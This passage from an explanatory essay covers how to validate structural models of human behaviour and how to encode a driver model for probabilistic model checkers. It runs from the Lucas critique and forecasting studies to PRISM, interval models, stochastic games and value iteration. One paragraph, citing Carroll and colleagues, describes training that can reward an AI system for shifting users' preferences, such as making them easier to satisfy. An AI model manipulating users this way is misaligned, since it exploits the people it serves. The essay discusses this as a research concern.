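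A test also needs *power*, meaning a good chance of rejecting a model that is wrong. Suppose a trial follows 100 drivers whose watching rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the average has a standard error of 1.5 points. For the planned software, the fitted rule forecasts 76.5% watching and the structural model 65.5%, and the trial would almost certainly show which is further from the truth. If the developer instead tests a much weaker version, whose warnings work only 5% of the time, the forecasts are 72.0% and 70.6%. If the structural model is right, the trial then has only about a 16% chance of rejecting the fitted rule at the usual 5% significance level, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 850 drivers. A fitted rule that passes a test on a small change may therefore still fail badly after a large one.

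### Forecasts made before the change

The best-known test of this kind concerns the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway that was still under construction around San Francisco when Daniel McFadden set out to forecast its use. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, estimated how they chose between the existing ways of getting to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The model described each way of travelling by features such as waiting time and the distance to a stop, so it could represent a railway nobody had yet used. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, gives the results:

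| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast had been about 15% of work trips. BART's initial forecast of its total 1975 ridership was also too high, at 258,500 against an actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

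The forecast of BART's share was almost exactly right, but McFadden writes that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much they would rely on cars and buses to reach the stations. It also overestimated bus use. In total, it put about four trips in every hundred in the wrong category. Comparing the model with the official forecast also doesn't cleanly test it against a fitted rule. The official forecast rested only loosely on the standard method of the time, which projected flows between districts from their size and the travel time between them, and McFadden says it included some boosterism.

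Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, ran a stricter comparison. In 1982 a large American firm unexpectedly offered older office workers a bonus of 3 to 12 months' salary if they retired that year. The economists estimated several models from departures in 1980 and used them to predict who would leave in 1982. Their sample had 993 men aged 50 or over, 800 of whom were still at the firm when the offer came.

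The fitted rules were *probits*, statistical formulas that relate the chance of retiring to variables such as age, earnings and pension wealth. The other models were structural. In the *option value* model, a worker compares retiring now with retiring at the best single future date. In the *dynamic programming* models, the worker solves a problem like the driver's, in which the choice stays open each year. The chi-square statistic in the table measures the gap between predicted and actual departures at each age, and a smaller value means a better fit.

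| Model | 1980 departures, used for estimation | 1982 departures, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probit that fitted 1980 best | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Probit with age and calculated option value | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, extreme value shocks | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The best probit fit the 1980 data better than any structural model but forecast 1982 much worse. The statistic for 1982 ranged from 57 to 512 across the ten probits and from 24 to 44 across the structural models. Departure rates under the offer were typically about twice their normal level, so the test had ample power to distinguish the probits from the structural models.

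The cash bonus offer was much less useful for choosing among the structural models. Lumsdaine and colleagues concluded that the more complex dynamic programming rule approximated behaviour no better than the option value rule. The two dynamic programming versions in the table assume different shock distributions and imply very different patience, with discount factors of 0.62 and 0.92 a year. Both forecast the response to the offer reasonably well, so a successful forecast did not establish how much these workers valued the future. All the option value models also missed a jump in retirement at 65 that earnings and benefits did not explain.

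A randomised experiment makes the comparison cleaner, because a control group shows what would have happened without the new policy. In 1998 Mexico's government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school, starting with a randomly chosen set of villages. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and births using only families who had not received the subsidy. They could still forecast its effect because children's wages varied. School cost a family more in lost income where a child could earn more, and a payment for attendance reduces that cost. They then compared the forecast with the experimental result. According to the abstract of the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, the predicted effects "track the experimental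 results". The method assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages their child gives up, but they might well see government money paid on condition of attendance differently.

*Incentives Work*, by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012), combined a model with an experiment on teachers in rural India. Half of a group of village schools received cameras that recorded the teacher's attendance each day. Teachers in those schools earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for each day they worked beyond the tenth. They were absent 21% of the time, against 42% in the comparison schools. Late in the month, a teacher with too many absences to pass ten days gained nothing from coming in, while one who had already passed ten days gained 50 rupees. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan used this difference to estimate how teachers weighed money against a day off. They then used the model to predict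 attendance without the daily incentive, which they could check against the comparison schools, and attendance under a later version of the pay rule. They reported that the model predicted both well.

Structural forecasts can also fail when researchers misjudge who will be making the choices. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi (2017) forecast the effects of a Boston school reform that changed which schools thousands of families could apply to, and published the forecasts before the reform took effect. In one of the two grades they studied, a simple ad hoc model did as well as the structural models, mainly because Pathak and Shi had forecast poorly who would apply. Given the applicants' actual characteristics, the structural models did better than the ad hoc one. Re-estimating the structural models on choices made after the reform did not significantly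 improve them, which suggests that families' tastes had stayed the same. A developer would make the equivalent error by modeling drivers correctly but misjudging which drivers install the update.

The spoken warnings change what an existing action leads to, and none of the policies in these five studies did that. The retirement bonus, the school subsidy and the teachers' pay rule all add known amounts of money to payoffs, and the response to such a change is identified even when the payoffs are not. BART was a new option, but McFadden could describe it by the same features as a bus. Boston altered the list of schools. The five studies therefore support structural forecasts of how drivers would respond to a fee or a reward much better than they support the 65.5%. They may also make the method look more accurate than it is, since researchers have less reason to write up a forecast that failed.

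### Tests on macroeconomic data

Lucas's argument implies that fitted relations should break when government policy changes, but many economists who looked for such breaks in decades of data did not find them. In 1992 Carlo Favero and David Hendry studied the demand for money in the United Kingdom. They found that the process governing the money supply had changed at one point, and reasoned that if people had rational expectations, the relation describing money demand should have changed with it. Yet a single relation with constant coefficients fitted the whole period. A 1995 survey by Neil Ericsson and John Irons reported similar results from many other studies using this kind of test.

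One reason may be that the tests have little power. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, measured their power by simulating economies in which the critique is true. The people in them form rational expectations about the future and know the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. Halfway through each simulation, the rule changes by about as much as estimates suggest the American rule changed around 1980. By one such estimate, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation before 1980 and by 1.53 points after 1987. Rudebusch had to scale these figures up somewhat because the earlier rule would have made the simulated economy unstable.

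Rudebusch generated 240 quarters of data at a time, 120 under each rule, and did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. On each set he estimated a model without expectations, of the sort Lucas warned against, and applied a standard test for a change in its coefficients at the midpoint. When the coefficients are constant, this test falsely detects a change 5% of the time. Here they did change, but the typical detection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. The rates were this low even though the test used the correct date and the simulated people understood the new rule at once, both of which make a change easier to detect. When he made the economy more than twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45%.

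These results undermine stability tests as evidence against Lucas, because with 60 years of quarterly data the tests would usually find stability even in an economy where his argument holds. Rudebusch argues that the tests miss the change mainly because it is small, and that the coefficients fitted under the different rules were close enough to give similar forecasts. Jesper Lindé had found significant shifts in 2001, also with simulated data. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's economy reproduces real fluctuations poorly and that its central bank sets the quantity of money, which is hard to interpret for much of the period. The two simulations disagree because they assume different economies, so neither shows how large the shifts are in the real one.

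Even on Rudebusch's account, the stability extends only to changes of the size seen in the past, and a fitted model that survived those changes would not necessarily suit a policy outside historical experience. The weak version of the driver software, with its forecasts of 72.0% and 70.6%, is like the changes he simulated, but the first release of software that keeps drivers aware half the time they look away is outside historical experience.

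Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, takes the British finding as correct, while acknowledging that others dispute it, and offers an explanation that keeps rational expectations. His example has two equations, in logarithms:

price(t) = c · E price(t+1) + d · money(t) + shock

money(t) = q · money(t−1) + shock

E is people's forecast, c and d describe the economy, and q is the government's policy. If c·q is below 1, there is only one stable solution, and an econometrician who relates this year's price to last year's money finds a coefficient of

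d·q / (1 − c·q)

With c and d both at 0.5, a change in q from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers this coefficient from 0.82 to 0.33. That is the break Favero and Hendry expected to see. If c·q is above 1, however, the model has many equilibria, because today's price can be high simply since people expect it to be high tomorrow. The data then follow

price(t+1) = price(t)/c − (d/c) · money(t) + surprises

and q does not appear. The government can change its policy without changing this relation at all, even though everyone is perfectly rational.

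Farmer's explanation has to specify which equilibrium people end up in. He supplies a rule by which they revise last period's expectation using the latest outcome, and shows when following it is fully rational. He also mentions the competing idea that people use rules of thumb for a while after a policy change. Several equilibria can hide an effect in another way, as the adaptive driver software shows. If the fleet stays at 71.4% when the adaptive version replaces the silent one, the fitted rule will look perfectly stable until something moves the fleet to the other equilibrium.

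Economists developed structural models so that their "deep" parameters of taste and technology would stay fixed when policy changed, but researchers have rejected stability for some of these models too. Rudebusch lists three: an investment equation derived from firms' optimal choices, a general equilibrium model with explicit optimisation, and a strongly forward-looking model of inflation and output.

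An estimate may drift because the model is wrong about something else, even if people's tastes have not changed. Suppose an analyst assumes that drivers ignore the future, although they have a discount factor of 0.9. Under the old software, the analyst estimates a payoff from watching of 1.386 for an aware driver and 0 for one who is out of touch. Under the new software, the same method gives 0.906 and −0.481. Both estimates have fallen by 0.48, although the drivers' actual payoffs have not changed, because the analyst has mistaken a fall in the future benefit of watching for a change in taste. Stability tests are therefore useful when building a structural model. Instability is a sign that the model has left something out, though the test alone does not show what.

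### How well models transfer to new settings

A developer may wonder whether a large machine-learning model trained on enough behaviour could replace the structural model. Economists have compared the two approaches most thoroughly in laboratory data, where the usual task is to predict a person's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that the person values as highly as a given gamble. A standard economic model has one parameter, α:

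certainty equivalent = (Σ pᵢ·zᵢ^α)^(1/α)

Here pᵢ is the probability of winning the prize zᵢ. With α at 0.5, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to the person. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains how to judge such a model by its *completeness*:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

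Flexible algorithms give an estimate of the lowest achievable error. Economic models come close to it in several laboratory settings, including gambles with two or three outcomes and average cooperation in repeated games. Liang notes that machine learning predicts better in other settings, such as bargaining and people's future jobs and wages.

But completeness compares models on data like those used to estimate them. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) trained black-box algorithms and economic models on certainty equivalents from some experiments and tested them on others, with different people and gambles. As in the retirement study, the black-box algorithms predicted better within an experiment, but the economic models transferred more reliably to new ones. The comparison does not test the Lucas critique directly, because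 the subjects are told the odds of each gamble. They don't have to work out how a new policy will behave, and no policy changes what happens to them later.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) introduced DSGE-Gym, a set of simulated economies that includes policy changes. DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, the usual type of structural model for a whole economy. Xu solved eight such models, the largest a European Central Bank model with 230 variables, and trained several kinds of predictor on simulated histories. Each predictor estimated the next period's variables from the current ones and the shocks. Prediction errors are measured in units of the variables' normal standard deviation, so an error of 1 is as large as an ordinary fluctuation.

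In the simplest economy, errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08 for histories like those used in training. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had an error of 3.8 for shocks five times the usual size. Xu then changed a government or central-bank policy rule in each economy and compared two ways of training. *Narrow* training used only histories under the old rule. *Wide* training used the same number of observations, which the structural model generated under large shocks and a range of policy rules.

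| What changed | Linear predictor, narrow | Linear predictor, wide | Transformer, narrow | Transformer, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.690 | 0.021 | 2.913 | 0.297 |
| Interest-rate rule | 0.210 | 0.055 | 0.194 | 0.140 |
| Interest-rate rules in two countries | 0.271 | 0.066 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Unemployment benefit | 5.681 | 0.020 | 4.230 | 0.146 |
| Cost of starting a firm | 18.882 | 0.028 | 15.114 | 0.297 |

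The size of the change explains much of the variation between rows. Both interest-rate changes kept the economy close to conditions that had already occurred, and the narrowly trained predictors did fairly well. The other three changes created new conditions, and the predictors' errors became enormous. Their accuracy under the old policy did not predict these errors, as Lucas had argued about economists' forecasting models.

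Xu cautions that the improvement from wide training was measured on policy rules within the range of the training data, so the networks had practised on similar cases. The comparison also lacks a control in which the extra data come from something other than a structural model, so we cannot tell how much the economic structure contributed beyond the added variety. In one experiment, a simplified linear version of the correct structural model had an error of about 0.80 under large shocks, compared with about 0.37 for an ordinary neural network.

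The more serious limit for testing whether parameters stay fixed is that the structural model generated both the training data and the answers. The households in DSGE-Gym have constant preferences and rational expectations because the equations specify them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a network can learn to imitate a structural model, not whether real people behave like one. Xu warns that if the true economy departs from the model, the synthetic data can be "confidently wrong". A network trained on simulated drivers with the enjoyment payoffs would quickly and accurately reproduce the 65.5% forecast, whether or not real drivers have those payoffs.

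### When the AI system changes what people want

All these tests treat stable tastes as formed before a person encounters the new policy. But an AI system that talks to people for hours a week might change those tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's payoffs can change over time and the AI system's actions can affect how they change. It shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing what its users want, in ways the users would not endorse. For example, a system rewarded for satisfying users can earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy.

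Carroll and colleagues also compare eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose preferences change. Each definition either tolerates some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. This is a problem for safety specifications written in terms of people's welfare, because people may judge the same outcome differently if their tastes change after the release. A specification about whether drivers watch the road avoids this problem, but predicting whether they will watch it still depends on what tastes they will have.

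Economists have a standard reply, which George Stigler and Gary Becker set out in 1977. An apparent change in taste can come from accumulated experience in a person whose underlying preferences are constant. Someone who listens to a lot of music comes to enjoy it more, but the rule by which listening increases enjoyment stays the same. On this view, the modeller should include the part that changes in the state. The driver's state could include a phone habit, which is present or absent, tends to form while looking away, and lowers the payoff of watching. The payoffs for each combination of awareness and habit stay fixed, as do the chances of acquiring or losing the habit in given circumstances, so the structural model can be solved as before.

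The reply is mathematically correct, but it doubles the number of payoffs that the data leave free, from two to four. The driver now has four states instead of two, and hence eight payoffs, while the records supply only four choice probabilities. The records also do not show who has the habit. A driver who looked away a lot last month and still does today may have formed a habit, or may always have been prone to looking away. The modeller also has to decide whether drivers foresee the habit, because someone who expects it to grow may put the phone in the glove compartment.

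A forecast can be correct even if people's tastes have changed. Suppose that after months with the new software, drivers watch 71.2% of the time when aware and 38.2% when out of touch, exactly as the structural model forecast. In the model, this happens because drivers learned what the warnings do while their payoffs stayed the same. But drivers would behave the same way if they had never noticed what the warnings do and months with the software had made watching less rewarding by 0.344 in both states. Learning halves the future benefit of watching, which lowers the value of watching by 0.344, and the change in taste lowers its present payoff by the same amount.

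| Share of minutes watching | Drivers learned | Tastes changed |
|---|---|---|
| New software, warnings work half the time | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Later version, warnings always work | 63.7% | 71.2% |
| Return to the old software | 71.4% | 57.0% |

The forecast of 65.5% would pass the four-step test in both cases, but in the second case the model would be wrong about the drivers, and the error would appear only with the next change. To tell the cases apart using the last row, the developer could return a random group of drivers to the old software after some months, tell them so, and see whether they go back to watching 71.4% of the time. But if tastes have changed, those drivers would be less attentive than before the update, with no warnings to make up for it. Surveys of what drivers think the warnings do would also help.

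Adding habits to the state also assumes that the modeller knows how habits form in response to whatever the AI system will do. The developer could forecast the effect of more frequent warnings without new data on drivers only because the engineers had measured the effect of a single warning. For persuasion, an estimate from older sources could be far off. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A modeller who had estimated the effect of conversation on donations from canvassers' work, and assumed it was the same for an AI system, would have underestimated the AI system's effect by a factor of almost three.

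## Giving the human model to a verifier

A model of drivers that has passed such tests must still be put in a form the verifier can process. For systems that involve chance, the verifier is usually a *probabilistic model checker*, a program that calculates how likely or how frequent an event is in a mathematical model. A modeller can describe the driver to it in at least four ways, and whether the driver-assistance software passes depends on which one the modeller chooses.

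### What a probabilistic model checker takes in and returns

The first input is a model made of states and transition probabilities. In the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, the modeller writes it as a set of commands. Each command has a condition and a list of possible changes with their probabilities. Let p be the probability that an aware driver watches the road, and q the probability that an out-of-touch driver does. The new software, whose warnings keep a driver who looks away aware half the time, then needs two commands:

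- If the driver is aware, the next minute begins aware with probability 0.5 + 0.5p, and otherwise out of touch.
- If the driver is out of touch, the next minute begins aware with probability 0.5 + 0.5q, and otherwise out of touch.

The second input is a property in a formal language. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, 2024) require a probability of at least 0.9 that a mobile robot finishes its journey without a collision. The driver's property concerns a long-run average, so the modeller gives a reward of 1 for each minute of watching and asks the verifier for the average reward per minute.

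If the model leaves no choices open, it is a Markov chain, and the checker returns a single number and a yes or no. If the model leaves some choices open, it is a Markov decision process, and the checker returns the smallest and largest values over every way of making those choices. The modeller can therefore decide how much of the driver's behaviour to fix in advance.

Some tools also accept p and q as symbols and return a formula. For the new software, the share of minutes spent watching is (p + q) / (2 + q − p). The forecast of 65.5% is far below the 75% that the specification required earlier. Suppose the developer argues that the warnings now do part of the work, and lowers the requirement to 60% of minutes in the long run. The formula then reduces the specification to

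4p + q ≥ 3

so a change in how aware drivers behave matters four times as much as the same change in out-of-touch drivers.

The old records do not fix p and q under the new software, because they do not show how unpleasant it is to look away while out of touch. Call this cost m. The enjoyment payoffs set m to 0 and the worry payoffs set it to 1. The four encodings give these results:

| Encoding of the driver | What the verifier receives | Lowest share of minutes watching | Is 60% proved? |
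|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice probabilities | p = 71.2%, q = 38.2% | 65.5% | Yes |
| Set of parameters | Every m from 0 to 1 | 51.4% | No |
| Goal-directed player without shocks | Payoffs, for any m from 0 to 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Unrestricted behaviour | No assumption about the driver | 0% | No |

### Fixed choice probabilities

The simplest method is to enter the structural model's forecast for m = 0 in the two commands. The checker returns 65.5%, so the specification holds with 5.5 points to spare. The computation is trivial here and fast even for large models, but the proof covers only one kind of driver. The checker also does not check where the numbers came from. If the modeller entered the old 80% and 50%, it would return 76.5% without any warning.

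Several published studies of driving use this method. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) models a driver in ACT-R, a psychological framework that represents memory, perception and their limits. The driver comes up behind a slower car on a two-lane highway, misjudges the distance by a random amount, and becomes more likely to change lanes as the gap closes. To keep the number of states manageable, the model stores each lane change as a single step calculated in advance.

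In one scenario, the driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car moving at 15. PRISM computed a crash probability of 0.489. Eiras and colleagues then used PRISM to choose the suggestions and small steering and speed corrections from an assistance system that would minimise crashes, which reduced the probability to 0.242. Real drivers crash far less often in this situation, so the comparison is more informative than either figure alone. The driver model's parameters came from earlier ACT-R work, and Eiras and colleagues left validation against new data to future work.

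The paper gives the driver a fixed *responsiveness*, the probability of following a suggestion. In the model, a driver who ignores the suggestion changes lanes exactly as often as one without the system. The model therefore can't represent drivers becoming less careful because the system is there, and its proof has the weakness Lucas found in economic forecasts.

Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, describe a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller can switch two alerts on or off and choose between two speeds. The driver's state, the alerts, the speed and a flag for whether the controller is active make 48 combinations, but there are about 10¹⁴ possible controllers. A genetic algorithm searched these controllers, using a model checker to score each candidate on risk, nuisance and progress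 over four hours of driving. The search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer.

The model needs the average time a driver takes to move between attention levels for every combination of alerts and speed. The paper calls these times much harder to determine than the controller's. It suggests estimating them from published studies, controlled experiments or recorders in cars, and leaves controllers that tolerate variation between drivers to future work.

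Data on ordinary behaviour can also leave out the moments that matter for safety. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) describes a controller trained to follow other cars the way people do. The controller could not be guaranteed to avoid collisions, because the training data contained no emergency braking. Adding a separate safety state made the guarantee possible. Designers can change their own controller in this way, but a modeller who finds the same gap in a model of drivers has to find out what drivers do in an emergency.

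### A set of parameters

If the records don't determine m, the developer can give the verifier every value of m that fits them. A *parametric* Markov model writes the transition probabilities as formulas in the unknown quantities, and the verifier works out which values satisfy the specification. An *interval* Markov model gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit, and the verifier looks for the worst combination within those limits. *Robust* Markov decision processes allow sets of transition probabilities with other shapes, and the aim is to find the strategy that does best against the worst member of the set.

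For the driver, the analyst solves the decision problem again for each m:

| Cost m | Watches when aware | Watches when out of touch | Share of minutes watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 38.2% | 65.5% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 32.2% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 59.3% | 26.7% | 51.4% |

The proof fails when m can be anything from 0 to 1, but the table shows that the specification holds if m is below about 0.40. To repair the proof, the developer needs evidence that m is below that value.

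A set can also cover assumptions that have no single parameter, such as the Gumbel distribution of the shocks. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2019) replaces the Gumbel distribution with every distribution within a chosen distance of it, and finds the smallest and largest values the forecast can take. Analysts use the assumption twice, to estimate the payoffs and to predict the response. For a wide class of models, Christensen and Connault reduce the search over infinitely many distributions to a small convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably. With a limited sample, however, the two ends of the range are estimates, so the proof has to treat them as assumptions.

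### One unknown in several places

Interval models are convenient because the checker can pick the worst probabilities for each state separately. But when the same unknown affects several states, this can make the bound much weaker than necessary.

Suppose the engineers do not know the rate w at which the warnings keep a driver aware, but drivers learn it from experience. As w rises, drivers are more often aware after looking away, but they also watch less. With the enjoyment payoffs, the structural model gives 71.4% watching if w is 0, 65.5% if it is 0.5, and 63.7% if it is 1. The share is at least 63.7% for every w, so the specification always holds.

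An interval model instead receives three separate ranges: p between 63.7% and 80%, q between 30.5% and 50%, and w between 0 and 1. The worst case takes the lowest value of each, which gives a share of about 46%, and the specification fails. In this case, drivers behave as if the warnings always worked, although they never do. If drivers do learn w, no such drivers exist. If some drivers badly overrate the software, the low bound is a useful warning, though an explicit model of their beliefs would show how much they have to overrate it for the specification to fail.

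Separate ranges for p and q do not loosen the bound in the case of m. Both fall as m rises, and the share falls with each of them, so the worst combination is the one that m = 1 produces. Where separate ranges do loosen the bound, the modeller can keep the unknown as a shared symbol. Finding the exact worst case is then NP-hard in general, although it is easy in a model with two states. Alternatively, the developer could bound the quantity that decides the specification. Christensen and Connault's method bounds a single number, which could be 4p + q, instead of p and q separately.

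### A goal-directed player

In the first two encodings, the analyst calculates the driver's response before the model checker starts, but in a *stochastic game* the checker calculates it. Each player chooses actions to earn their own rewards, and chance determines the next state. This encoding suits software that adapts to its users, like the version described earlier that reads hazards aloud only when the fleet's attention falls below 68%.

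PRISM-games extends PRISM to such games. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) gives a method for checking properties of equilibria between several groups of players who move at the same time. It concentrates on a type of *stopping game*, which is certain to end, so the developer would have to describe a journey of limited length instead of a long-run average. PRISM-games also looks for an equilibrium that is best for the players as a group, which need not be the worst one for safety.

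*Rational verification* checks whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium or in every equilibrium. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) cites a tool by Toumi, Gutierrez and Wooldridge that does this for Nash equilibria. In the standard version, each player's goal is a logical formula, and verification time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas.

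Game models also tend to leave out the shocks, which can be a serious error. Suppose the driver has the enjoyment payoffs and always takes the action with the higher value. For an aware driver, always watching is worth 5.62 and looking away is worth 4.60, so this driver never looks away once aware, and the long-run share is 100%. With the worry payoffs the values are −3.38 and −3.58, and the share is again 100%. The game passes the specification for every m between 0 and 1, although the same payoffs with shocks give shares as low as 51.4%.

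To avoid this, the modeller can add a chance event before each decision, such as a phone that buzzes or stays silent. With ten levels of temptation, each state splits into ten, and the levels only approximate the continuous distribution in the structural model. Alternatively, the modeller can calculate the choice probabilities elsewhere and go back to one of the first two encodings.

Researchers have used game models when they knew little about how a person would act. Lu Feng and colleagues studied a drone that watches a road network with help from a remote operator, whose workload, skill and fatigue affect the mission. They modelled the operator's behaviour with probabilities where these were known, and otherwise treated the operator as a second player. Sebastian Junges and colleagues took models of human movement, learned from people carrying out tasks in a virtual environment, and translated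 them into Markov decision processes. Adding a robot that must move among these people turned the model into a stochastic game, for which they could compute strategies with guarantees.

### Unrestricted behaviour

The modeller can also leave every choice open and have the checker find the worst possible behaviour. This encoding needs no data about people and cannot be wrong about them. But it allows a driver who never watches the road, which brings the share to 0%, so it gives no useful bound on watching.

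It can still prove other properties. If the warnings work half the time whatever the driver does, every driver begins at least 50% of minutes aware. Assuming that drivers have the enjoyment payoffs raises this guarantee to 82.8%.

A verifier can prove much more about a system that has its own fallback. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher designed their controller for lane-keeping systems covered by a 2020 United Nations regulation, which can stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The safety proof then does not depend on the driver, and the human model is needed only to predict how often the car will stop on the motorway. These stops are a nuisance and carry some risk themselves.

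### When the software cannot see the driver's state

The encodings so far assume that each party knows the current state when it acts. But the software cannot observe whether a driver is aware, so it has to choose its alerts based on eye movements and steering. A *partially observable* Markov decision process represents this by letting each choice depend only on past observations.

The software then has to work with the probability that the driver is aware, which can take infinitely many values. Suppose the driver starts out aware, behaves according to the enjoyment payoffs, and gives the software no further information. The probability is 85.6% after one minute, 83.2% after two and 82.8% after three, with a new value each minute. If the software can choose between two alerts every minute, there are 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible sequences of alerts in an hour, and each can lead to a different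 probability.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that some questions of this kind are *undecidable*. No algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether some strategy reaches a goal with more than a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. The question is decidable when the number of steps is fixed, but the best known methods still take exponential time in the worst case.

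Modellers can sometimes ignore the problem safely. If the driver's behaviour is unrestricted, letting the driver see the full state cannot improve the worst case, so a proof remains valid. Giving the software access to the full state is unsafe, because the proof would then apply to software with more information than the real software has.

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues instead limited what the controller can do. Its alerts depend on the latest output of a neural network that classifies the driver's attention, and on whether separate checks support that output. They used data from a driving-simulator study, including drivers' eye movements, heart rate and skin response, to train the network and measure how often it was wrong. The model includes these error rates, so it remains an ordinary Markov chain.

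The model's four variables are the current alerts, the driver's attention, a turn marker and the next alerts, and they have at most 576 combinations. The search for good controllers had a time limit of five hours on five processors. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues also designed controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. Those controllers did not perform as forecast, and none met the limits on risk and nuisance. The simulator data showed how to recognise inattention, but predicting how the alerts will change it is a separate task.

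### Proving the driver specification

A checker that receives p and q can confirm the 65.5% but cannot tell whether they solve the driver's decision problem. The proof has to include that step too. With m as a symbol, the value D of starting a minute aware under the new software solves

D = m + log(1 + exp(0.562 − 0.9·m + 0.45·D)) − log(1 + exp(−0.825 − 0.9·m + 0.45·D))

The model is small enough for a proof by hand that covers every m at once.

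1. The two expressions inside the exponentials are the gaps in value between watching and looking away. They always differ by about 1.386, the logarithm of 4, so p and q rise and fall together. The condition 4p + q ≥ 3 holds exactly when the aware driver's gap is at least log 2, or 0.693, which gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3.
2. The aware driver's gap is 0.562 − 0.9·m + 0.45·D. The condition is therefore D ≥ 0.291 + 2·m.
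3. If D had exactly this value, the right-hand side of the equation would be m + log 3 − log 1.5, which is m + 0.693.
4. The right-hand side rises by at most 0.15 when D rises by 1. The true D is therefore at least 0.291 + 2·m exactly when m + 0.693 is.
5. This last inequality holds when m is at most 0.40.

Larger models need a computer, which can find an *enclosure*, an interval certain to contain the solution. For m = 0, the right-hand side is more than 0.763 when evaluated at 0.763 and less than 0.765 when evaluated at 0.765. Because the right-hand side rises so slowly, D must lie between them. At the lower end, 4p + q is 3.23, so the specification holds. The computer only has to round the logarithms and exponentials in the safe direction at each step.

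Computing an enclosure for a whole range of m raises the problem of shared unknowns again. For m between 0 and 0.35, the lowest true share is 60.7%. A program that combines the highest m in the range with the lowest D gets only 57.2%, because it treats m and D as independent even though a high m comes with a high D. If it splits the range into five equal pieces and handles each separately, the specification holds in all five. With several unknowns, the number of pieces multiplies and the method becomes slow.

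Solvers for *nonlinear real arithmetic* automate this splitting. The modeller asks the solver for values of m and D that satisfy the equation but violate the specification, and if the solver establishes that none exist, the specification is proved. Many such solvers accept only polynomials, which rules out the equation's logarithms and exponentials. Others, such as dReal, accept logarithms and exponentials but allow a small numerical tolerance. dReal's result is exact when it finds that no solution exists, but a possible violation may be due to the tolerance, so dReal cannot settle cases very close to m = 0.40.

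The result also depends on what drivers believe. The steps above, with their belief in place of the correct 50%, show how much overrating of the warnings the proof can tolerate:

| Cost m | Highest believed success rate at which 60% still holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 50% |

The developer therefore needs evidence about both m and drivers' beliefs. The trial of the weaker version, whose warnings keep drivers aware only 25% of the time, could provide the evidence about m. Drivers who have learned how often those warnings work should watch 67.8% of the time if m is 0 and 64.7% if it is 0.4. If m is 0, a trial with 100 drivers has about a two-in-three chance of showing, at the 95% confidence level, that they watch more than 64.7% of the time. With 200 drivers, the chance is about 90%. This again assumes that payoffs don't change between versions.

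### Checking the solver

Model checkers have bugs, like other software, and their best-known algorithm, *value iteration*, can return wrong answers even when implemented correctly. It starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly until two successive results are close. Suppose a car drives forever with a one in ten million chance of crashing each minute, so that it is certain to crash eventually. The algorithm starts at 0, and the first round raises the estimated probability of a crash to 0.0000001. If it is set to stop when a round changes the estimate by less than a millionth, it stops there, although the correct answer is 1.

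*Interval iteration* avoids this error by computing a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when they are close. In the car example, the upper bound stays at 1 while the lower bound rises slowly, and the two come within a millionth of each other after about 138 million rounds. The method may be slow, but a user who stops it early can see how wide the range still is. The program must first merge groups of states in which the system could circulate forever, or the bounds may never get close.

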